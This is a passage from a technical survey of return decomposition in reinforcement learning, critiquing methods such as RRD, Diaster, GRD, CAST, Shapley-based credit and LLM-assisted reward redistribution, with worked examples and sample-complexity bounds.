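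With T = 1,000 and the default K = 64, w is about 0.015, but the penalty multiplies it by T². If the step rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty equals the squared error from missing the return by 121 points. RRD's step rewards therefore do not generally sum exactly to the return, even with a perfect network and unlimited data.

Ren and colleagues compared RRD with a version that subtracts an estimate of the variance and so minimises the ordinary regression loss. Over 30 runs per task, RRD, which keeps the variance penalty, learned faster in most of the MuJoCo tasks and usually ended with a better policy. Its final policies also usually beat IRCR's. They varied K from 1 to 128 and found that relatively large values generally worked better, but raising K from 64 to 128 clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early.

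These results support a moderate penalty, but they don't show that smooth rewards are closer to the true ones. Ren and colleagues point out that the penalty also reduces the noise in the network's updates, which could improve training by itself. Their learner also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the regression matches undiscounted returns, so two exact decompositions can lead it to different policies, as in the earlier example of routes X and Y.

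### Scores for parts of an episode

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-trajectory Reward*, cut each episode in two at a random point. Their method, Diaster, trains a recurrent network F to score any part of an episode so that the two scores add up to the return. The loss is

(F(first part) + F(second part) − G)².

If the cut comes before the first step, the first part is empty and scores 0, so F also learns to predict the return of the whole episode. A step's contribution is the increase in F when that step is added to the first part. A second network, r̂(s, a), learns to predict this increase from the current state and action alone, and the agent trains on its output.

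In the tree, a cut after the first action gives F(a) + F(L in A) = 3 and three similar equations. These are the original four equations, and they leave F(a) and F(b) free. The loss does not determine their values, so they depend on the network's architecture, starting weights and training.

The same freedom remains in longer tasks. If F fits every cut exactly, the scores before and after a step satisfy

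F(steps 1 to t) − F(steps 1 to t − 1) = F(steps t to T) − F(steps t + 1 to T).

The left side doesn't depend on what happens after step t, and the right side doesn't depend on what happened before it, so both must be a function of the state and action at step t. The second network can reproduce that function. Its rewards then sum to the return of every episode, so they are just another exact Markov decomposition. Potential shaping of these rewards would fit every cut equally well.

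If no Markov reward fits the returns, the second network averages over different histories and the sums change. Consider the hard case with a and b both leading to M. With the four episodes equally common, the best fit gives:

| Episode | Return | Sum of Diaster's step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| aL | 3 | 1 |
| aR | −5 | −3 |
| bL | 2 | 4 |
| bR | 2 | 0 |

Both columns average 0.5, the expected return of the random policy. Lin and colleagues prove this kind of equality in expected return for the policy that defines the averages, and conclude that the goal of training doesn't change. But return equivalence requires it for every policy. Here a policy that always plays bL appears to be worth 4 instead of 2, while the best policy, aL, appears to be worth only 1. Ordinary least squares gives the same four sums, so cutting the episode does not avoid the problem.

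Lin and colleagues compared Diaster with RUDDER, IRCR and RRD on seven MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. Diaster learned faster than IRCR and RRD on most tasks and did slightly worse on HumanoidStandup. They also varied the number of cuts on four tasks, and one or five cuts worked best on each. With no cuts, the network learned only to predict whole returns, and performance was poor on all four tasks. Performance was also poor on all four with a cut after every step, which makes the method ordinary return regression. But ordinary regression has exact solutions that preserve the best policies, so its poor results probably come from how well the network fits long episodes and how easily an agent learns from the resulting rewards.

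Performance fell on all four tasks when the agent trained directly on the increases in F, without the second network. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the history dependence of the increases, which makes learning less stable.

### Step rewards as random variables

In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025), each step reward has a normal distribution with a mean μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a). To evaluate step i, the method samples rewards for all the other steps and subtracts them from the return. The remainder is the reward that step i would have needed. The loss for the step is

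log σᵢ + (remainder − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²).

The samples consist of the other steps' means plus random noise, so

remainder − μᵢ = (G − Σₜ μₜ) − noise from the other steps.

The means therefore affect the loss only through their sum. Any two decompositions with the same sums and standard deviations have the same loss, so the method leaves the means as ambiguous as ordinary regression does. In the tree, c and d are still free. If every σ is 1 and the method adds no noise, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error, apart from constants. Xiao and Jiao also describe a version with skewed distributions, but its loss contains the same difference, so the ambiguity remains.

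The standard deviations determine the weight of a prediction error. If all steps have the same σ, the average loss is smallest when σ equals the error in the episode's return, and the loss keeps falling as that error approaches zero. The method therefore drives the sums towards the returns wherever the model can fit them. When returns are noisy, a larger σ reduces the influence of unpredictable episodes.

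Xiao and Jiao motivate the method by the correlation between consecutive rewards, which ranges from 0.30 in BipedalWalker to 0.92 in Hopper among the tasks they trained on. They argue that earlier methods miss this dependence, but their model draws each step's noise independently, and its means depend only on the current state and action. It represents correlated rewards through correlated states, as ordinary regression can.

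On six simulated control tasks, the method learned faster than RRD on most and reached higher returns, with the clearest gains on Hopper, Humanoid and Walker. RRD was the only baseline, and it used samples of 64 steps while the new method used whole episodes, so the results don't separate the effect of the likelihood from the effect of using every step.

### Generative Return Decomposition and its identifiability claim

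None of the losses described so far identifies the true step rewards. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) claim in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* that a causal model can. Their method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), represents the state as a list of variables, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. It learns which variables and parts of the action influence the reward, and which influence each variable at the next step. These influences can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

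Their Proposition 1 assumes that the learner observes states, actions and returns, but not step rewards. It also assumes that the reward function and the causal graph stay the same over time, and that no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones. Finally, it makes two standard assumptions, the *Markov condition* (variables are independent wherever the graph implies it) and *faithfulness* (they are independent nowhere else). It concludes that the reward function, the step rewards, the causal graph and the transition function are identifiable.

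For the rewards, the proof has five steps:

1. Each step reward is a function of the state and action plus independent noise, rₜ = g(sₜ, aₜ) + εₜ.
2. The function g is a weighted sum of known *basis functions* φ, so g(s, a) = Wᵀφ(s, a) for some list of weights W.
3. Let ζ(τ) be the sum of φ over the steps of an episode. The return is then G(τ) = Wᵀζ(τ) plus the summed noise.
4. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ‖W‖² gives W = (λI + ZZᵀ)⁻¹ Z G, where Z has one column ζ(τ) for each episode.
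5. Since this formula gives a single W, the data identify W, and with it the reward function and the arrows that lead to the reward.

The first two steps are assumptions about the reward, and the third follows from them by addition (the proof omits discounting for simplicity). The fourth is the regularised least-squares formula again. With one basis function per state-action pair, it is exactly the estimator of Efroni and colleagues.

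The fifth step does not follow. The penalty makes λI + ZZᵀ invertible for any data, so the formula would give a single W even for one episode. As the penalty goes to zero, the solution from aL alone assigns 3/2 to each of its two steps and 0 to every other step reward in the tree. The solution from all four episodes approaches the minimum-norm solution, whichever column describes the true rewards. In both cases, the answer is unique only because of the penalty.

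The data alone determine W if the summed features have full rank, meaning that ZZᵀ is invertible without λ. Equivalently, no nonzero choice of weights gives a reward function that sums to zero over every recorded episode. This requires at least as many episodes as basis functions, and enough variation in the summed features across episodes. In the tree with six separate step rewards, Z has rank 4, and the two missing dimensions are the shaping directions.

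A smaller set of basis functions can have full rank. Suppose one feature counts action a and another counts action L. The four episodes then have the totals (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the returns give a weight of 1 to a and 2 to L. This is the decomposition that gives one point for a, and it is the only exact fit of this form. But if the environment really gives all the reward at the end, the reward for L depends on the state, and this decomposition is wrong. Full rank identifies the true reward only if the true reward has the assumed form.

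Assuming the Markov condition and faithfulness does not make the per-step rewards identifiable. The original tree violates faithfulness because the first action completely determines the next state, so one could exclude it as a counterexample. Suppose instead that a leads to A nine times in ten and otherwise to B, while b does the reverse. We can still add 1 to both rewards at the start and subtract 1 from all four rewards in A and B. Every return stays the same, and every arrow in the graph can stay the same too. Tests of independence can at best establish which variables affect the reward, not how large it is at each step.

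The claim also covers the step rewards themselves, including their random noise. Even if the data determined g exactly, a learner could infer only the sum of the noise over the episode from the return, so it could recover at most each step's expected reward.

Other parts of the proposition are better supported. The learner observes the next state directly, so it can estimate the transition function by ordinary regression on single steps. This regression also requires full rank, but it doesn't use episode returns.

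The rewards can be identifiable too, in tasks with enough variety. Suppose that all episodes have the same length and that any state-action pair can occur at any step, whatever comes before or after it. Replacing one pair with another changes the return by the difference between their rewards. The returns therefore determine all such differences and, because the length is fixed, the overall level of the rewards. A robot that runs for 1,000 steps is closer to this situation than the tree is, because it passes through similar states at many different times and has the same reward function throughout. This variety may help explain why the method works, although the proof doesn't use it.

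In practice, GRD replaces the fixed basis functions with neural networks. It minimises the squared error in the return, the error in predicting the next state and a penalty on the number of arrows. Its choice of per-step rewards therefore depends on the assumption that few variables influence the reward and on the biases of the networks. The penalty is small, but the method does not force the per-step rewards to sum exactly to the return.

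On the Ant task, where 84 of the 111 state variables are unused, the learned graph mostly left them out. It kept the arrows from every part of the action to the reward, which is correct because the true reward penalizes large actions. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the learned step rewards for sample episodes beside the true ones, which the method had never seen, and the two followed each other closely. This is good evidence that GRD can come close to the true rewards on this task, but it doesn't show that the returns alone determine those rewards.

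GRD also achieved higher returns than IRCR and both versions of RRD on all eight MuJoCo tasks, over five runs each. On HalfCheetah it reached about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best competitor, and on Ant about 6,500, compared with 6,000. GRD also shows the policy only the state variables that affect the reward directly or indirectly, which accounts for part of this gain. Its returns fell on every task when the policy received the whole state.

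The strength of the penalty on arrows mattered as well. On Swimmer, the average return after a million steps, with its standard deviation across runs, was:

| Penalty on arrows from state to reward | Share of state variables kept | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 159 ± 25 |
| 0.000003 | 0.50 | 220 ± 102 |
| 0.000005 | 0.66 | 262 ± 94 |
| 0.00005 | 0.17 | 158 ± 90 |

A moderate penalty gave the highest average, although the runs varied widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a graph with too many arrows includes irrelevant variables, while one with too few omits variables that the true reward depends on. If the returns alone identified the graph, the result should depend much less on the penalty, at least with enough data.

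### Dividing the return among several agents

*A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's approach to teams. Its method, CAST, divides a team's return among time steps and agents. Earlier methods often assume that the team's reward at each step is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. CAST allows interactions between agents, such as a medic making the attackers more effective. At each step, a function g transforms the individual rewards into a list of the same length, whose entries sum to the team reward. The team rewards then sum over time steps to the return.

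The identifiability result assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and an invertible g, meaning that the transformed rewards determine the individual ones. Under these assumptions, the data identify which state variables affect each agent's reward, and they identify each individual reward up to an invertible transformation, such as a logarithm. This claim is weaker than GRD's because it doesn't guarantee that the actual reward values can be recovered.

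The proof sketch first recovers the transformed rewards from the data, then uses results from nonlinear independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to recover the individual rewards. Invertibility helps with the second stage. The first stage is difficult because the learner observes only one sum over all agents and steps, and many different sets of terms can add up to the same sum.

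A task with two agents and a single step shows this. Suppose the team earns 1 in state X and 0 in state Y. Agent 1 might earn the point in X while agent 2 always earns 0, or agent 2 might earn it while agent 1 always earns 0. The returns are identical in both cases, and g can be the identity, which is invertible. But the state affects a different agent's reward in each case, and no invertible transformation turns a reward that is always 0 into one that depends on the state. The stated assumptions are therefore insufficient. The result would need a further restriction that separates the agents' contributions and, for a task with several steps, one that separates the steps.

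CAST states in its second proposition that training on an increasing transformation of an individual reward is equivalent to training on the true reward. That holds for a single choice with deterministic rewards, but it can fail when an agent adds up several rewards. For example, rewards of 1 and 1 have a lower total than rewards of 0 and 3, but their square roots have a higher total (2 versus about 1.73). Zhang and colleagues report that CAST outperformed earlier methods on simple simulated team tasks, which suggests that its rewards are useful for training even though the theory does not guarantee that they are the true ones.

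## Choosing by fairness axioms, causal explanations or a language model's judgement

Regression penalties select step rewards by their size or smoothness. Other methods select them by how much each step contributed to the result, which can be judged in several reasonable ways. Suppose an agent sets two switches, one after the other, and the return is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. In an episode that returns 1, the second switch might deserve all the credit, because the result was still open until the agent set it. The first might deserve it all if the agent always turns on the second afterwards. An equal split also seems fair, since neither switch achieves anything alone.

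All three answers are consistent with the returns, because a decomposition can assign any reward c to turning on the first switch, as long as it then assigns 1 − c to turning on the second and −c to leaving it off.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's payoff among its members, called players. The rule starts from a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every possible set S of players. If the players join one at a time in random order, a player's *Shapley value* is the average amount by which its arrival raises the payoff:

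φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain player i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the switch task, the players are the two actions. Let v(S) be the return if the agent keeps the actions in S and leaves every other switch off. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains both actions and 0 otherwise, so whichever action is added last raises the return from 0 to 1. Each action is last in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2.

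*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists the four axioms behind the rule:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the payoff of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set of other players receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's shares also add.

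Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) outlines why. Some games, like the switch task, yield a fixed amount only if every member of some group takes part. In these games, the null-player axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency divide the amount equally within it. Every other game is a sum of such games, some with negative amounts, so additivity determines how its total is divided.

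Q-value differences give another split. If the agent turns on the second switch 90% of the time after the first, the expected return after the first is 0.9, so the first switch receives 0.9 and the second receives the remaining 0.1. The Shapley split of one half each doesn't depend on how often the agent turns on the second switch.

### What the axioms leave open

The Shapley value is unique only once the players, the baseline and the payoff of every set of players are fixed. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) studies explanations of model predictions. It points out that Shapley's axioms govern how the payoffs are divided, and it proposes further axioms for choosing the payoffs.

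The baseline is what happens in place of an action outside the set. If the baseline itself earns a return, the shares add up to the episode's return minus the baseline's. For the episode with both switches on, four baselines give four answers:

| Baseline | First switch | Second switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| First off, second on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each on with probability 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
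| First always on, second on 90% of the time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The credits also depend on what counts as a player. If the agent must lift a cover before it can press the second switch, the episode has three necessary steps, and each receives 1/3. The first switch's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its role is the same. For a language model, the players may be segments of its reasoning, as in SCAR, a method Zhang describes. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), they are the agents in a team. That method approximates an agent's Shapley value by removing that agent alone and measuring the drop in reward. The same shortcut would give each switch a credit of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ensures that the credits sum to the return by normalising its estimates into positive fractions of it, much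 as RREDCoT's softmax does.

The method also needs a payoff for every set of steps, which *What makes you unique?* (2021) and Shapley's theorem both take as given. In the switch task, the four returns supply these payoffs, but an episode of 20 steps has about a million sets, and most of the corresponding episodes may never have happened. When chance plays a part, the method must also specify which random events stay the same when an action changes. It therefore needs a simulator or a model of the task in addition to the recorded returns.

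An example from Zhang shows that logs may not determine whether an action raises or lowers the return. A hidden coin determines the agent's action, and every recorded episode returns 1. In one possible world, action 1 always succeeds, but action 0 would have failed whenever the coin selected action 1. In another, the roles are reversed. Both worlds produce the same logs, but action 1 raises the average return by 1/2 in the first and lowers it by 1/2 in the second.

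### When credit depends on later actions

Even when Shapley credits sum exactly to the return, a standard learner may not be able to use them. Suppose turning on the second switch reduces the return by 0.6, so that the return is 0.4 with both switches on, −0.6 with only the second on, and 0 otherwise. Against the all-off baseline, the episode with both switches on gives the first a credit of 0.5 and the second −0.1. If the agent turns on only the first, both receive 0. With the first switch on, the second therefore receives more credit when it is left off, although turning it on raises the return from 0 to 0.4.

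These credits add up to the return of each episode, but most standard learners judge an action only by its own reward and the rewards that follow. After turning on the first switch, such a learner compares −0.1 for turning on the second with 0 for leaving it off, so it leaves the switch off and loses 0.4. It ignores the 0.5 credited to the first switch, even though that credit also depends on the second action. Return equivalence therefore preserves the best choice for a learner that adds up rewards over the whole episode, but may not for one that ignores earlier rewards that depend on the current action.

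### Replaying an episode with other actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* treats the actions of one recorded episode as players. A simulator replays the episode with some actions replaced by actions from a baseline policy. When the replay takes the recorded action in the recorded state, it reuses the recorded outcome. If it reaches a different state, it draws new actions from the agent's policy and new outcomes from the simulator. The difference between the recorded and replayed returns measures what the replaced actions contributed, and the Shapley formula divides this difference among the actions. The method samples a few sets of actions instead of trying every set.

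Redrawing the later actions avoids the mistake in the example with the cost. With the all-off baseline, turning on the second switch after the first now receives 0.2 more credit than leaving it off. This is half the true difference, but it has the right sign.

The credits sum to the episode's return minus the return of a replay in which the baseline chooses every action. According to Theorem 3.7, the credits preserve the optimal policies. This is true for a fixed baseline policy μ, because the expected total credit for a policy π is then J(π) − J(μ). The expected total of μ's advantages is the same. The proof also requires the all-baseline replay to draw its actions independently of the recorded ones.

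In training, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. If the baseline changed with the policy under comparison, every policy's credits would have an expected total of J(π) − J(π) = 0 and could not be used to rank the policies. The argument works for a single update if the baseline stays fixed at the pre-update policy.

There is also a gap in the proof of the supporting lemma. According to the lemma, training each action on its own credit gives the correct average update, but the proof only covers training every action on the sum of all credits. In the original switch task with the all-off baseline, training an action on its own credit gives exactly half the correct update.

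The experiments used small tasks with long delays or noisy rewards. In one, the agent takes 100 actions, but only the first affects the final reward, and every reward contains heavy noise. The method learned the right action in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and 5% for PPO. In another, the agent chooses between a branch where its last action determines the reward and one where a coin flip does. Several existing methods did as well or better without added noise, but the new method beat them all when noise was added.

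A third task requires an unbroken chain of correct actions and offers a smaller reward for stopping early. Every method began with one successful episode in memory. Only Shapley credit combined with a memory that replays high-credit episodes more often continued to work well beyond ten steps. This combination needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not less simulation overall, since it replayed each episode 16 times.

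In a grid task where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps, the credits depended strongly on the baseline. Nearly every step received similar credit when the baseline was random, whereas the steps after the door received almost none when the baseline already headed for the goal but ignored walls.

The simulator supplies the outside knowledge here, and it must be able to restart from recorded states. An inaccurate simulator can divide the credit wrongly. It can also distort the totals, because replays mix recorded outcomes with simulated ones, so the error depends on which actions the agent took.

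### Moving reward along an explanation

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, replace the simulator with a language model's knowledge of how things work. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a finished episode and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each. A program discards the weak links in the resulting graph, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 and moves the whole reward back to the cited events in those proportions. It can then move the reward from those events to the events that explain them, up to a chosen depth. If an event has no explanation, the reward stays there.

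Suppose the model attributes the success to the two switches, with weights of 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second. At depth one, they receive 1/3 and 2/3 of the credit. If the model also cites the first switch as the reason for turning on the second, then at depth two the second switch's 2/3 moves to the first, which now has all the credit, and the total is still 1.

In an episode of Crafter, a survival game, the agent received 4 points at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first pass moved the points to these achievements. The second pass kept the total at 4 but gave some of the points to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the achievements possible.

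Corcoll and colleagues trained agents on Crafter with all rewards delayed to the end of the episode. Plain PPO performed close to random play. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, their explanation method earned about twice as much reward as LaRe, which uses a language model to choose the inputs of a reward regression. In WordCraft, a game about combining items, all three methods solved the easy version, but only the explanation method solved the harder one.

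A wrong explanation doesn't change the undiscounted total, but it puts reward on the wrong steps, which can slow learning. It can also mislead a learner that discounts or ignores earlier rewards, because the model's explanation of each episode uses the outcome. Much of the benefit comes from the model's knowledge of the task. In a simulated film-recommendation task, agents received less reward when the researchers hid the film names from the model. In a video task where the model's input was mostly anonymous identifiers, its redistribution did worse than the simulator's step rewards.

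A potential can prevent later events from affecting earlier credit. The conversation tasks in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* come in pairs that differ in one private fact, such as whether a colleague can attend a meeting. After each turn, the agent states the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a program checks the plan against the rules of both versions. A language model marks whether the private fact has come up yet. The potential depends on the program's checks and the language model's marks, not on later turns, so an error by the language model only moves credit between turns. The method raised a small model's success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 25.0% for PPO with the whole reward given at the end.

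### Letting a language model choose what matters

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaRe, in which GPT-4o reads a task description and writes a program that computes a few relevant factors for each step. For a simulated robot that must stand up from the floor, one program reduces 376 state variables to six factors, including torso height and torque size. A neural network then learns to turn the factors into step rewards by ordinary regression on the episode returns.

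The sums are therefore only as accurate as the fit. Assuming that the true reward depends only on the factors, Qu and colleagues prove a tighter version of Efroni and colleagues' error bound. The bound still does not tighten for errors that leave every return unchanged, but a good choice of factors can reduce the number of such errors.

The switch task without the cost shows both possibilities. Suppose the only factor is the number of switches that are on after each step, and let f(k) be the reward when k are on. Turning on only the first switch gives 2f(1) = 0, and turning on both gives f(1) + f(2) = 1. So f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1, which assigns all the reward to the second switch. The fit is exact and unique, but only because this factor excludes every other decomposition.

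Suppose the factor records only whether the agent turned on a switch at this step. The reward is b if it did and a if it didn't, and the returns require 2a = 0, a + b = 0 and 2b = 1, which no values of a and b satisfy. The best fit is a = −1/8 and b = 3/8. The rewards for turning on both switches then sum to 3/4 instead of 1, and those for turning on only one sum to 1/4 instead of 0. More data would not fix this, because the program has discarded information that the reward depends on.

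Qu and colleagues test whether the program runs, because without this check at most 40% of the programs did. The check doesn't show whether the factors are the right ones, but their experiments suggest that the factors were mostly good. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average error in the step rewards was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for ordinary return regression. Agents trained with LaRe sometimes did better than agents trained on the true step rewards. Since GPT-4o may have been trained on material about these popular benchmarks, Qu and colleagues also designed a new task in which three agents spread out to form a large triangle, and LaRe again did better than the other redistribution methods.

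LaRe also outperformed a version in which the language model wrote the whole reward function. Qu and colleagues suggest that the language model may combine relevant factors incorrectly. Regression on the returns can correct such a mistake, but it cannot add a factor that the model left out.

### Contribution and earned reward

One objection to all these methods is that a step's contribution differs from the reward it earned. For example, two versions of the switch task could use different hidden programs to assign rewards during the episode. One program gives a point when both switches are on. The other gives a point as soon as the first is on and subtracts it if the agent leaves the second off. With both switches off as the baseline, each switch has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both versions, which matches neither program's rewards.

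Return data cannot settle which program is running, because the two programs give the same return in every episode. A method that uses only returns must therefore add an assumption or compute something other than the earned rewards. This is the usual defence of such methods, and it is a fair reply to the demand that they recover those rewards. It does not show that the Shapley value or a language model's explanation is the right substitute. Anyone who could read the program's log would know what each step earned, whichever fairness axioms a method satisfies.

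If the only reward is a grader's score for the finished episode, the per-step rewards are already known, because every step before the last earned zero. Credit for earlier steps is then a tool for learning or explanation. Zhang argues that a claim about credit should state which alternative action it assumes and how the episode would continue, since different choices define different quantities. Zhang also warns against treating a plausible explanation as a measured causal effect. In the two-switch example, "half each" is a complete answer only if it is given with the all-off baseline.

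## How much the ambiguity costs when the aim is a good policy

An agent can learn a good policy even if nobody knows which steps earned the reward. If the learner has the exact return of every possible episode, the ambiguity doesn't affect which policy it finds best. With limited data, learning from returns can take more episodes than learning from step rewards. How many more depends largely on *coverage*, meaning how well the recorded episodes visit the states and actions that another policy would visit. The increase is moderate with good coverage but can be exponential with poor coverage.

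### Why the undetermined part does no harm

Efroni and colleagues write the expected return of a policy as

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the average number of times per episode that π takes action a in state s. This list is a weighted average of the rows of the matrix N, so a change that leaves every episode's return the same can't affect J(π), in line with the theorem on return equivalence.

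In the original tree, aL, aR, bL and bR return 3, 1, 2 and 0. A random policy takes a in half of its episodes, followed by L in a quarter of all episodes and R in another quarter. Raising Φ(A) by 1,000 adds 1,000 to the reward for a and subtracts 1,000 from both rewards in state A, so the policy's expected return changes by 1,000 × (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4) = 0.

This argument holds only if the data determine the return of every episode the policy can produce. Otherwise, a learner may prefer a policy just because the data don't determine its return, as in the earlier example without bR.

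### A bound for regression on returns

Jia and colleagues measure this risk for a fixed dataset of n episodes, all collected by one policy μ. Each episode has H steps and an exact return between 0 and 1. The learner has a list of m candidate reward functions, which includes the true one, and picks the candidate r̂ that fits the returns best by least squares. Let Ĵ(π) be the expected return of π under r̂. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

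|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ k √(H³ · C(π) · log(m/δ) / n),

where k is a fixed constant. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest value, over all steps h and all state-action pairs, of

(probability that π takes a in s at step h) / (probability that μ does).

Each factor has a simple meaning:

- Because n is under the square root, four times as many episodes halve the bound.
- The logarithm makes a long list of candidates affordable. A model with 50 adjustable numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 1,000⁵⁰ candidates, but the logarithm of that is only about 345.
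- C(π) is large if π often does something that μ rarely did, and infinite if μ never did it.
- H³ comes from the proof, and later work has reduced it.

The bound applies to expected returns, not to per-step rewards. The list may contain many shaped versions of the true reward, and the learner may pick any of them.

Coverage of single steps is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole episodes. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state is the step number. If μ chooses uniformly at random and π always takes the first action, π takes that action twice as often as μ at every step, so C(π) = 2. But π produces its only possible episode 2²⁰ times as often as μ, or about a million times. A simpler analysis that compares the probabilities of whole episodes would have this factor of 2²⁰ in its bound instead of 2.

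To find a good policy, Jia and colleagues split the dataset in half. They fit r̂ to one half, use it to label every step in the other, and give the labelled data to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. The extra loss is at most about twice the bound, with C(π) replaced by its largest value over all policies the algorithm might choose. Even if the dataset recorded step rewards, coverage would still matter, because the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to C/ε² in the worst case.

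### Why errors that cancel in the data also cancel elsewhere

Least squares controls only the total error of each recorded episode. Let f(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) be the error in one step reward, and f(τ) the sum of these errors over an episode. Large errors of opposite sign can cancel within f(τ), and one might expect another policy to combine the steps so that they no longer cancel. The *Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma* of Jia and colleagues limits how much this can happen:

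E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ k H³ C(π) E_μ[f(τ)²], up to logarithmic factors.

In the original tree, a large Φ(A) is harmless even if the fit is slightly off. Suppose all the true reward comes at the end, and the fitted model gives 100 to a, −97.1 to L in A and −98.9 to R in A. The step errors are 100, −100.1 and −99.9, but the predicted returns of aL and aR, 2.9 and 1.1, are each wrong by only 0.1. For every policy that reaches A, the error of 100 is followed by an error of about −100, so the policy's expected return on these episodes is wrong by at most 0.1.

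When two routes lead to the same state, a model's step errors can cancel in some episodes but not in others. Let a and b both lead to M, and suppose the step errors are 100 for a, 0 for b, −100 for L and 0 for R. The errors cancel in aL and bR but not in aR or bL. If μ chooses at random at both steps, half of the recorded episodes have an error of 100 or −100, and least squares rejects the model. A model can fit the returns well only if the errors before M are nearly the same on both routes.

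The lemma depends on the data coming from a single Markov policy μ. Suppose the dataset instead pools two sources, one that always plays aL and one that always plays bR. All four actions are then equally well covered, and C(π) is only 2 for a policy that plays aR, but the model with errors of 100 still fits every recorded episode exactly. Pooled data can therefore cover single steps well and still leave a large error undetected.

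The general proof applies the same idea to every state, with a small tolerance η:

1. Call a state s good if, in most of μ's episodes through s, the error before s is within η of some number Φ(s) and the error from s onward is within η of −Φ(s). Under a Markov policy, what happens after s does not depend on how the agent reached s. If the errors on either side varied widely, many episodes through s would have a large total error. Such states must therefore be rare in the data if large total errors are rare.
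2. On a transition from s to s′, the step error f(s, a) must be within 3η of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Otherwise most episodes with that transition would have a total error above η, so these transitions are rare too.
3. The new policy makes any transition at most C(π) times as often as μ at the same step. Over H steps, its chance of meeting a bad transition grows by a factor of at most H · C(π).
4. In an episode with only good transitions, the values of Φ nearly cancel between neighbouring steps. The total error is at most 5Hη.

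With a tolerance of zero, the formula in step 2 is undiscounted potential shaping. The lemma is therefore an approximate version of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. If the returns nearly match, the error is nearly a shaping term wherever data are plentiful. In the proof, one H in the factor H³ comes from summing the probabilities of a bad transition, and the other two come from squaring a tolerance proportional to H.

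Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the powers of H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, state a resulting inequality as

(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ H C(π) E_μ[f(τ)²].

This inequality bounds the average error instead of the average squared error, and bounding the average error is enough to compare expected returns. Using it in Theorem 1 would replace H³ with H. For episodes of 100 steps, the number of episodes required by the bound would fall by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants.

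The sharper inequality has a short proof that treats f as if it were a reward. The total f(τ) is the sum of the first action's Q-value, the later actions' advantages, and the random noise from each transition, all computed for μ. These parts are uncorrelated under μ, so their mean squares add up to E_μ[f(τ)²]. Under π the noise still averages zero, and the mean square of each of the other H parts grows by a factor of at most C(π). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the factor H · C(π). Shaping errors drop out because a shaping term has zero advantage everywhere and, with Φ = 0 at the start, a first Q-value of zero.

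### Why the result is weaker for text

If the state is the whole text so far, covering single steps is no easier than covering whole episodes. Jia and colleagues point out that the last state and action together contain the complete answer. C(π) is therefore at least as large as the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of writing that answer.

These ratios multiply across tokens. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 100-token answer, it is about 14,000 times as likely to write the whole answer. For a 23,000-token answer, an increase of 0.1% per token makes the new model nearly 10 billion times as likely to write it.

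The lemma still holds, but it gives little protection. At M, random data pair each beginning with each ending, which exposes errors that do not cancel. Texts never merge, so data on one beginning give no information about the endings of another unless the reward model generalises between them.

Neural networks generalise between similar texts, and C(π) does not account for this. Ren and Xie note that theorists can use a less demanding measure of coverage, which compares policies only through the functions the learner considers. Practical results also suggest that the worst case is a poor guide. Yuan and colleagues trained language models by fitting one squared error per answer, with the whole text as the state and no step rewards. Their method scored on average 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

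### The price of one score per episode

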